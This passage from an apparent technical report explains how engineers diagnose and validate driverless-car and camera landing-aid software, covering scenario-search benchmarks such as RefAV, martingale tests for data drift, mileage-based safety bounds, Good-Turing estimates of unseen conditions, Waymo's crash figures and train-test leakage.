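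This estimate needs only geometry. Testing whether the software would have corrected itself is harder, because the recorded images show only the view from the path the car took. Once the replayed car leaves that path, a simulator has to generate the images, and any flaws in them may affect the result.

To measure the error, the engineer needs a better estimate of where the yellow line was. Software in the data centre can use a larger model and doesn't have to run in real time. It can also use images recorded after the event, when the car was closer to a distant stretch of the line and there was less glare. Suppose the new estimate shows that the car's was wrong by up to 0.9 metres. A person should still check the new estimate against the images, because the larger model may have followed the strip too.

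The engineer then computes embeddings of the company's other failure clips and groups similar ones together. The roadworks clip falls into a cluster of 14. Three of these show tram rails or tar seams, which look similar but may have confused the car for other reasons. The other 11 show ground-off strips in low sun on a wet road, and all come from the same motorway during the evening rush hour in the same fortnight. The engineer cannot tell from the clips alone whether the cause was the sun, the water, the heavy traffic or the particular machine that ground off the lines.

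A simulator can separate some of these explanations. The engineer first checks that the simulated scene produces the same error as the real one, then changes one factor at a time:

| Change to the simulated scene | Largest error in lane position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 m |
| Dry road | 0.2 m |
| Sun high in the sky | 0.1 m |
| No ground-off strip | 0.1 m |
| No other traffic | 0.9 m |

In these invented results, the error occurs only when the water, the sun and the strip are all present, and traffic is irrelevant. Starting from the failed scene matters because adding any single factor to an ordinary dry road at midday would not have caused a large error. Removing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If glare and dirt on the camera were both present and either was enough to cause the error, removing one would change nothing, and the engineer might wrongly dismiss both. Testing combinations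 avoids this, but ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations.

After running more simulations to find the limits, the engineer can state the triggering condition. It might be a wet road with the sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon, roughly ahead of the car, and a ground-off strip within a metre of the valid line. The engineer then searches the archive for more cases, including ones in which the car drove correctly, to learn how often the condition leads to an error. Some of the cases become a permanent test that every new software version must pass.

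### Three ways to search an archive

Rules work well for anything the car has measured or engineers can calculate. Engineers can work out the sun's position from the time and place, and use the car's heading to tell whether the driver was facing it. Wiper use suggests a wet road. A rule that combined these with a map of roadworks could find most of the relevant drives without examining any images. It would miss unmapped roadworks, and it could not tell a ground-off strip from a clean surface.

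Embeddings let an engineer search with an example instead. The software compares the embedding of the roadworks image with those in the archive and returns the closest matches. A search with the whole image might return hundreds of motorways at sunset, whereas a crop of the road surface is more likely to return strips. The engineer doesn't need a name for the condition, but the embedding must represent the relevant detail. Some networks learn from images and captions together, so engineers can also compare an image with a written description.

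Vision-language models can answer questions about an image, and a language model can turn a request into a program that searches recorded tracks. Companies already offer searches in ordinary language. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, gives the example of searching for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind with a construction site nearby.

### How well language search works

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces the main public test, a benchmark built from 1,000 recordings of American driving, each 15 to 20 seconds long. It contains 10,000 descriptions, such as a car with a stroller to its left, each paired with a recording. A search system must decide whether the described scene occurs in the recording and, if so, find the matching objects and moments.

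A language model wrote most of the descriptions by combining 28 simple functions, such as "turning" and "changing lanes", into programs and putting each program into words. The researchers ran the programs on labelled tracks of every object and checked the results on video. The automatic process succeeded about 70% of the time, and checking took 200 hours. One program meant to find a car following a cyclist also matched a car and a cyclist travelling in opposite directions. Others reversed the relationship and searched for a car behind bicycles when the description was of bicycles in front of a car.

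The main score, HOTA-Temporal, combines two kinds of accuracy at the moments when the description applies:

HOTA = average over distance thresholds of √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy measures whether the system finds the right objects, and association accuracy whether it follows each one without confusing it with another. The thresholds set how far a predicted position may be from the true one. A perfect system scores 100, and marking every object as a match scores 13.3 even with perfect tracks. In the final version of the paper, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) compared several methods:

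| Search method | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Compare the embeddings of object images with the description | 17.2 |
| Keep every object of the type named in the description | 19.2 |
| Describe each object with a vision-language model and compare the texts | 20.2 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and the map | 37.2 |
| Have a language model write a program from the 28 functions (RefProg) | 50.1 |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition, an extension of RefProg | 53.4 |
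| RefProg with perfect tracks | 64.8 |

Embedding search did worse than keeping every object of the right type. It used a cropped image of one object at one moment, which shows neither the object's neighbours nor its motion, so it was poorly suited to finding a car that is changing lanes. The result is weak evidence about how well it would find a visible feature, such as a strip of ground asphalt.

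With perfect tracks, shown in the last row, RefProg's score rises by about 15 points, so errors in following objects explain part of the shortfall. Errors in the programs account for most of the remaining 35 points. RefProg's lead over GPT-5 is partly due to the choice of language model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs that scored 50.1. With GPT-5 writing the programs, RefProg scored 42.3, according to the supplement to *RefAV* (2026). The search cost $14, against $78 when GPT-5 received the tracks directly and $151 for the method that described every object.

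The benchmark probably overstated how well RefProg works. Of the 10,000 descriptions, 9,880 came from the same library of functions that RefProg uses to search, and only 120 were written by hand. For the 2026 competition, the organisers raised the number of annotated visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching recordings, according to *RefAV*'s project page. RefProg scored only 26.3 on the new test, while the best entry scored 38.5, according to the leaderboard in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The two tests differ too much to measure yearly progress, but the drop in RefProg's score suggests that the first test contained too few scenes that the functions could not express.

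*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came third in the challenge with a score of 36.4. The system uses a language model to write programs that search the recordings. In tests on a separate set of recordings, it scored 22.1 when the model wrote its programs in a single attempt. Repairing broken tracks raised the score to 24.0. The largest gain, to 31.5, came from making the motion functions less sensitive to noise and adding functions that query a vision-language model about things such as traffic lights and road surfaces. Letting the language model run its programs, inspect the results and correct its errors added another 2.5 points. Many first attempts had reversed a relationship, looked for the wrong type of object or set limits so strict that they found nothing.

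Cao and colleagues also reworded the requests without changing their meaning, which added one point. They had to forbid substitutions such as "overtaking" for "passing", because a small change in wording can produce a different search.

An engineer with a large archive may care more about finding the right clips than about following each object in them. The competition measures this with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-matching recordings that the system correctly rejects. The highest score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75%. If both parts of that average were 80.75%, a search of 100,000 clips for a condition that appears in ten would find about eight of them and wrongly return about 19,000 others. Newer language models may do better, and a search that ranks its results can put the most likely clips first. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests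 such rankings with about 2,000 requests and more than 600 videos. For a request with five matching videos, for example, the main score is the share of those five that appear in the first five results.

Davidson and colleagues consider RefProg too slow for real-world use because software must track every object before running the programs. *SMc2f* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes searching in stages, from coarse to fine.

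None of these scores shows whether a search could find the roadworks clip. Every description in RefAV refers to objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones, and a ground-off strip is not one of the labelled types. The engineer would also have to know what to search for, and nobody would search for a two-tone runway until one had caused an error.

### What Waymo found in 6.4 million miles

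*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search at Waymo for rare and difficult scenes to test end-to-end driving models, which compute a path directly from camera images. The search used rules based on automatic labels, along with the multimodal model Gemini, to look for a list of situations such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and route changes caused by construction. It selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total.

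Xu and colleagues call the strategy highly effective, and its 30% precision is good for such rare scenes. But the case study does not measure recall, which would require reviewing a random sample of the other 99.9%. The 0.03% is therefore the share of driving that matched the list and passed review, and the share that is difficult for a driving model could be much larger. For example, a smooth drift towards a ground-off strip might match none of the criteria.

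The published data set contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds. Human raters picked the moment in each clip when the car had to make a decision, then scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a safety violation, a traffic offence or a late reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model receives the score of the rated path closest to its own. The score is reduced if the model strays too far from that path, but never below 4.

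Poutine, the best model that the paper discusses in detail, averaged 7.99. A path needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible, but a model can average well above 6 and still fail often. For example, a model that scored 10 in two thirds of the clips and 4 in the rest would average 8. Some low scores might be unfair, though, because a model can choose a sensible path that the raters did not consider.

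The results also cast doubt on the common practice of finding errors by measuring how far a model's path lies from the one the car took. WayNet had one of the smallest distances but a lower rating than most other models, while HMVLM had a large distance and one of the highest ratings. An archive search that ranked clips by distance alone could therefore miss small differences that matter, such as passing a cyclist half a metre too close.

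Human judgement is not a perfect reference either. Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 of 1,000 clips as hazardous, and 50 clips appear on both lists. They agree on 900 clips, which is 90%, but two people marking clips at random at the same rate would agree on 82%. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

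A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 150 clips that at least one reviewer marked, the reviewers agreed on only a third. Detailed instructions like Waymo's point system help, but its raters may still deduct extra points when a path has several faults. If reviewers disagree this much, a company should have several people judge the same clips before treating a change in the number of hazards as real.

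### When the whole fleet's data change slowly

Some changes do not show up in any single clip but make the recordings as a whole less and less like the development data. For example, camera lenses get scratched, cars and lorries change shape over the years, and airlines move to new airports.

If engineers compare each day's images with old ones using a statistical test with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent days is 26%. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often engineers check.

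Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a test around a guessing game. After each drive or flight, a small neural network receives one new image and one old image in random order, and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. The test keeps a running score:

M<sub>n</sub> = e<sup>S<sub>n</sub></sup> ÷ [(1 + e) ÷ 2]<sup>n</sup>

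Here n is the number of guesses, S<sub>n</sub> the number of correct ones, and e about 2.718. The score starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The average of the two is 1, so random guessing does not raise the score on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. For the same reason, an alarm set at a score of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding if nothing has changed. If the network always guesses correctly, the alarm sounds after 13 guesses.

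Luo and colleagues tested this method in a flight simulator with an aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. The old images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones from progressively later in the evening. The method detected the change in all 100 trials, after 14 runs on average. An earlier sequential method took 161 runs and missed the change in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a change, the new method raised two false alarms.

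The researchers also tested a small robot that had to steer towards a docking target, and they covered a little more of the target after each run. The alarm sounded after 21 runs, and the robot first failed after 30. A warning like this is useful only if the change is gradual enough to leave time to respond.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes. With the formula above, the score tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than 62% of the time, so a subtle change may never trigger the alarm. The calculation also assumes that, without a real change, the order of the images would not matter. Images from the same run are too similar to meet this assumption, so the researchers took only one from each run. Approaches by several aircraft to the same foggy airfield would cause a similar problem. The alarm can also correctly detect a harmless change, such as the difference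 between summer and winter images.

### A worn camera or a new airport?

Engineers need to know what has changed before they can respond. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran two tests at once on the taxiing aircraft. One compared the model's inputs, which are camera images, and the other compared its outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A worn camera should mainly change the images, while a different airport's runway should also change how the aircraft moves and therefore the outputs.

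| Simulated change | Input alarm, average | Output alarm, average |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing camera noise | 15.5 runs | 26.2 runs |
| New airport | 22.7 runs | 16.4 runs |

Both alarms eventually sounded in both cases, because the noisy images also made the model's estimates worse and the new airport also looked different. Which alarm sounded first correctly indicated the cause every time. The second alarm followed about ten runs later with the noisy camera and six runs later at the new airport, so an engineer who looked only after both had sounded would need to check which came first.

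Knowing the cause of the error was important for choosing the right repair. Before either change, the model's mean squared error was 0.17. Camera noise raised it to 0.89. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.18, while retraining the model on recent images reduced it only to 0.43. At the new airport, the error rose to 0.77. Retraining reduced it to 0.23, but replacing the camera left it at 0.76.

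These were simulations with two prepared explanations. When Hindy and colleagues added changes in brightness and a third test designed to detect them, that test raised an alarm first in 89% of trials, and the camera-wear test did in the rest. A real fleet could meet a cause for which nobody has prepared a test, or several causes at once, such as an ageing camera at a new airport in winter. Comparing vehicles can help identify the cause. A change in only one aircraft's images probably comes from its camera, while a change in every aircraft's images at one airfield probably comes from the airfield.

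The two-tone runway shows how hard it is to tune such a test for a rare condition. The landing aid's fleet makes about 6,000 approaches a month, only 20 of them to the resurfaced runway, so a single test for the whole fleet would almost certainly miss the change. Suppose the fleet uses 300 airfields equally and the manufacturer runs a separate test for each. The test for the resurfaced runway could raise an alarm within the month, after at least 13 approaches. But with a 1% limit on each test's chance of a false alarm, there could be up to three false alarms on average across the 300 airfields. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% would mean raising each test's threshold from 100 to 30,000. The test for the resurfaced runway would then need at least 28 approaches, or about six weeks.

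## What do miles and flight hours prove about conditions not yet seen?

Companies often support safety claims with exposure, meaning the miles, hours or flights over which they have operated and observed a system. A long record without a serious failure limits how common such failures can be on average, but it is much weaker evidence about conditions the fleet has rarely met.

### Three divided by the miles driven

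Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and the chance of one is the same small number, λ, in every mile. The chance of getting through all n miles without one is:

(1 − λ)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−λn</sup>

The larger λ is, the luckier the fleet must have been. To find the highest plausible rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n miles without a fatal crash, the rate of fatal crashes per mile is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, n miles would pass without a fatal crash at most one time in 20.

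*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require enough driving to record 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so under four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate matches the human one.

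The 3/n limit includes failures in unfamiliar conditions, as long as those conditions keep turning up as often as before, but it limits only the average rate. If the landing aid's fleet made 73,000 approaches in a year without a large error, the overall error rate would be below one in 24,000. If only 20 of those approaches were to two-tone runways, the error rate there could still be as high as 14%. The record sets no limit for a type of runway that no aircraft has approached.

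### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. The usual limit for failures that could cause the loss of an airliner is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

The target failure rate is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the limit for each has to be low. But a 10% chance at that rate implies only about 100 million flight hours, so the whole fleet would retire with a thirtieth of the flight hours needed to show that the system meets the target.

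*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Engineers might also try to test a program, repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

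Simulation has weakened part of this argument. If 100,000 simulators each ran ten times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. But a simulator contains only the conditions that people have devised or taken from recordings, so simulated hours without a failure provide little evidence about how a system would handle a condition that nobody has thought to include.

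Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. A pilot using the landing aid can look out of the window, so the manufacturer might reasonably accept a large error once in 1,000 approaches. Its 200 aircraft could demonstrate that rate with 3,000 error-free approaches, or 15 days of flying. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that such measurements are valuable where engineers can make them, but doubts that they are practical for every system.

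### Adding evidence from before the first mile

The 3/n limit uses no information about a car except its mileage. Bayesian methods start with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the driving begins, and update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two numbers, a and b, which roughly represent having already seen a failures in b hours. After a further t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

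[(b + t<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (b + t<sub>0</sub> + t)]<sup>a</sup>

An observer with no prior knowledge can set a to 1 and b to 0. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the chance of another t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure is then one half, so a thousand hours of perfect operation give even odds on the next thousand. To get even odds on a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer needs to set b to 999,000, which means nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

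Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) took a Bayesian approach to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. One of the researchers explains in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the approach is meant to show how much driving adds to the claims a developer could already make. Any developer of a driverless car would take precautions, so it is unrealistic to start by assuming that nothing is known about the car's safety.

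Suppose evidence from design reviews and track tests makes it 90% probable that a car's fatality rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10% probable that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the lower rate rises to:

(0.9 × e<sup>−0.109</sup>) ÷ (0.9 × e<sup>−0.109</sup> + 0.1 × e<sup>−2.18</sup>) = 98.6%

The 3/n limit for the same miles would be nearly three times the human rate, so the prior makes a large difference. With a prior of 50% instead of 90%, the result would be 89%.

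The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a developer whose n earlier products all met their target. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so a claim of 90% would take eight successes. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and a company's first driverless car has no close predecessors.

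A prior can also leave out possible failure rates. The calculation above allows for only two, and if the real rate is slightly above the human rate, 100 million clean miles are much less reassuring. The mailing-list post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

### The chance that the next event is new

The calculations so far concern failures. A fleet's operator can also estimate how much of what the fleet will meet will be new to it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method for this in 1953, basing it on an idea of Alan Turing's.

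Suppose reviewers sort N recorded events into types, such as "mattress on the road". The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ N

With 40 such types in 50,000 events, the chance is 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

The formula works because the chance that the next event is of a new type is directly related to the expected number of types seen exactly once. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is absent from the first N events and then appears in the next is p(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance that it appears exactly once in N + 1 events is (N + 1) times as large, because it could appear in any of the N + 1 positions. Summing this second chance over all types gives the expected number seen exactly once, and dividing by N + 1 gives exactly the chance that the next event is of a new type. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting,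 sets out this identity. In its tests on text, where the true value could be measured, an estimate based on the identity was 6 to 14% too low.

The 50,000 clips that set off a trigger in the 20,000-car fleet could serve as the events. If reviewers found 40 types that appeared only once, about 40 of the next month's 50,000 clips should show a type not yet seen. These clips must come from many rare types, because a single type common enough to produce all 40 would already have appeared about 40 times. The estimate does not show how many rare types there are.

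Engineers usually need more than one example of a condition, so they may also want to know how much of the fleet's future lies in types seen only once. According to a related formula in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen k times is about:

(k + 1) × (number of types seen k + 1 times) ÷ N

If 25 types appeared exactly twice, the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen only once is 2 × 25 ÷ 50,000, or 0.1%. Adding the 0.08% chance of an unseen type gives a 0.18% chance that the next event belongs to a type with at most one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops a measure of this kind for deployed models, with the minimum number of examples chosen by engineers.

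*An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate is unreliable for small samples. After a single event it is always 100%. With 40 types seen once, chance alone could plausibly put it anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.11%. An estimate of zero means only that every type seen so far has appeared at least twice.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that companies cannot make these cars safe just by driving them, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and drive a billion miles in testing.

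| | Car with 100 types of surprise | Car with 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types found in a billion miles | Probably all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after perfect repairs | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |
| Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share | Close to 0% | About 99% |

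Both cars met about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but testing has made only one of them safe. The last row adds Good-Turing estimates to Koopman's example. They show that a company could tell the two cars apart by counting how often each type of surprise recurs.

Real conditions are not equally rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few are common and a very large number are each so rare that they hardly matter alone, but together they make up a substantial share. Suppose the frequency of a type falls as the square of its rank, so the tenth most common type is a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. If the type at rank r has probability c/r<sup>2</sup>, then after N events:

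- A type has probably not appeared if its expected number of appearances, Nc/r<sup>2</sup>, is below 1. This is true of ranks beyond √(cN).
- The probabilities of all types beyond rank R add up to about c/R.
- The unseen share is therefore about c ÷ √(cN), which equals √(c/N).

The constant c is about 0.61 here, because the probabilities must add up to 1. After 50,000 events, roughly 0.3% of future events will be new. Reducing that to 0.03% takes five million events, so a tenfold cut needs a hundredfold more driving. The cost depends strongly on how fast the frequencies fall:

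| Frequency of the type at rank r | Unseen share after N events | Extra driving for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r<sup>1.5</sup> | Falls as 1/N<sup>1/3</sup> | 1,000 times |
| Proportional to 1/r<sup>2</sup> | Falls as 1/N<sup>1/2</sup> | 100 times |
| Proportional to 1/r<sup>3</sup> | Falls as 1/N<sup>2/3</sup> | 32 times |

Ordinary software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as they found it. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold. Growth with the square root of running time would have been 3.4-fold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

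It is less certain that road conditions follow such a law. Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide that introduces it. A company could test the idea by recalculating the Good-Turing estimate as its clips accumulate. If a hundred times as many clips contain ten times as many types seen only once, the square-of-rank law fits. If the number of types seen only once shrinks towards zero, the fleet is running out of new types to find.

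A heavy tail of conditions does not necessarily produce a heavy tail of failures. A good model may handle a sofa on the road without having seen one, and a single repair may cover many kinds of furniture. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that companies need to catch only enough rare cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and warns that retraining may not fix even a known problem. His example is a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

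Companies currently rely on remote staff to help a car when its uncertainty is high. Koopman considers this reasonable as long as the car can detect when it needs help. The landing aid would not have detected a need for help on the two-tone runway, because the uncertainty it reported was small.

### What the largest fleets have shown

Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. In its previous report, covering 220 million miles, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and also found 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

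The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes, so Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That difference is large enough to rule out luck. The mileage is too small to do the same for deaths. At the American average, 270 million miles would produce only about three deaths, and even driving that far without one would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

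TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

Critics dispute how widely the comparisons apply. Zipper (2026) considers it still unknown whether robotaxis are safer overall than human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind Waymo's figures is peer-reviewed, but that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

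Empty cars could also distort the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so it lowers the injury rate even if it crashes just as often. Airbag crashes should depend less on how many people are on board, and they fell by the same 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

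Tesla's comparisons mostly concern customers' cars with a person supervising. The 74 to 84% reduction in emergency braking that Tesla reports for its supervised system describes the car and driver together. It does not show how many errors the driver corrected, and it measures emergency braking rather than crashes. Even billions of supervised miles could not support a 3/n limit for the car alone unless engineers worked out what would have happened each time the driver stepped in.

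Waymo has much stronger evidence about the average safety of its service than about its safety in rare conditions. Its fleet drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 130 years to increase the total miles it has driven a hundredfold, although the fleet is likely to grow.

### When the counts mislead

All these calculations treat events as independent, but cars with the same software make the same mistakes, often at the same time. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives blizzards, clock changes and people in Halloween costumes as examples. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a city. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle it, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time.

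Events that arrive together also distort the Good-Turing estimate. The 11 clips of ground-off lane markings all came from one motorway in one fortnight. The type looks well established if the company counts them as 11 events, but it has appeared only once if the company counts the roadworks as one encounter. Suppose that grouping clips this way turns 50,000 clips into 20,000 encounters and raises the number of types seen once from 40 to 100. The estimated share of new types then rises from 0.08% to 0.5%.

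The environment may change too. Suppose a fleet drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, but only one million of those miles were in snow. The 3/n limit on the fatal crash rate in snow is then 270 times as high as the limit for all driving. If the company expands to a snowier city, the overall limit no longer applies because of this distribution shift.

Reviewers must also agree on what counts as a type before they start counting. If they file everything under "roadworks" or "weather", they will soon stop finding new types, and if they describe every clip in full detail, each one will be unique. The Good-Turing estimate can therefore be anything from 0 to 100% for the same recordings. Small distinctions can matter. In Koopman's example, a car should move off from a fixed stop sign once a pedestrian leaning on its pole has crossed, but it should stay put while a road worker holds a similar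 sign.

Missed events weaken every estimate. If a fleet detects only a share q of its failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after n miles without a detected failure is 3/(qn). Triggers that catch 0.7% of failures, as in the 20,000-car fleet, make that limit about 140 times higher. Human crash records are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimate the total at 382, so using only reported crashes can make human drivers look twice as safe as they are. Reporting rules can also change while data is being collected, and Waymo (2025) notes that the federal rules behind its crash data changed in June 2025.

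### Does old mileage count for new software?

An update may repair one fault and introduce another. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a developer who relies on road testing alone must restart the mileage count from zero after every repair. They also reject discounting a failure once engineers have fixed it, because by that reasoning no failure would ever count.

Waymo's fleet covers about 17 million miles a month. If a fleet of that size received new software every month and the mileage count restarted each time, the miles driven on each version could show only that its fatality rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 16 times the average rate for American drivers.

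Koopman, Kane and Black allow for arguments that combine road testing with rigorous engineering analysis. A Bayesian calculation can combine the two. Suppose the analysis leaves a 5% chance that an update has introduced a new fault. If the fault would cause a death every five million miles, driving 17 million miles without a death reduces the chance that it exists to about 0.2%. If it would cause a death every 100 million miles, the chance falls only to about 4%. A month of driving can therefore reveal a disastrous update but not one that is only slightly worse than the previous version.

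The 5% needs separate support. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that in some large systems repairs eventually become as likely to make the system worse as better. Retraining a learned model can change its response to every image, so it is hard to argue that an update affects only one function.

Counts of conditions stay valid longer than counts of failures. A software update does not change how many runways have two-tone surfaces, so the landing aid's manufacturer can keep adding to its Good-Turing count across updates, provided it selects and sorts the recordings in the same way. The old error rate on those runways no longer applies, but the manufacturer can run the new version on the saved images. Reusing recordings this way works better for the landing aid than for a driverless car, because the car's new software might have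 taken a different path and seen different views.

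## How can field data be used for training without spoiling the tests?

The saved images of the two-tone runway can show whether a new version of the landing aid has fixed the fault only if that version was not trained on them. A network trained on them can memorise where the runway's corners are at the airfield with the red barn, and pass the test without learning anything about seams. But the manufacturer also wants the images for training, because they are its only real examples of the condition, and five clips of one runway are not enough for both training and testing.

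### How test data leak into training

Engineers call it leakage when information about the test data reaches the model during training. A fleet's recordings offer many routes for this:

| Route | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring images | Two pictures of the same seam, a tenth of a second apart | Keep each clip whole |
| The same drive | Two clips with the same rain and the same lorry in front | Keep each drive whole |
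| The same place on another day | The resurfaced runway in June and again in July | Keep each place whole |
| Other vehicles | Eleven cars passing the same ground-off strip | Group clips by place and date, whichever car sent them |
| Automatic labels | A labelling model that learned from the test clips labels the training clips | Train the labelling model on training data only |
| Simulated variants | Training images that a simulator generated from a test clip | Give each variant the same assignment as its original |

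Shuffling individual images is the worst way to split them between training and testing. If software put a random fifth of the landing aid's images into the test set, about 96% of the test images would have a training image taken a tenth of a second before or after, when the aircraft was 3.5 metres from its position in the test image.

The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating data by place, time and feature. It also describes how software can find existing leaks by computing a short fingerprint of each image (a perceptual hash) and looking for near matches between the training and test sets. This finds pictures that look alike, but it could easily miss the same street at night or from the opposite direction.

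Automatic labels can spoil a test even when the training and test images are kept separate. If one labelling model wrongly labels the ground-off strip as a lane marking in both sets, the car's model learns to follow the strip and the test counts this as correct. People therefore need to check the test labels, especially in the conditions the test is meant to cover.

### How much shared streets inflated the scores

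The clearest measurements of leakage between places come from online mapping, in which a model uses a car's sensors to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. Lilja and colleagues, in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), examined the two public data sets that most researchers used. Both put each drive entirely in the training, validation or test set, but the cars had returned to the same streets on other drives. In nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, 79% of validation images and 86% of test images were taken within five metres of a training image. In Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, the figures were 45% and 42%.

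The researchers divided the data again so that training and testing used different places, then retrained the models. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and here rewards lines drawn within 0.5 to 1.5 metres of the true ones. These are the results for a leading model, MapTRv2:

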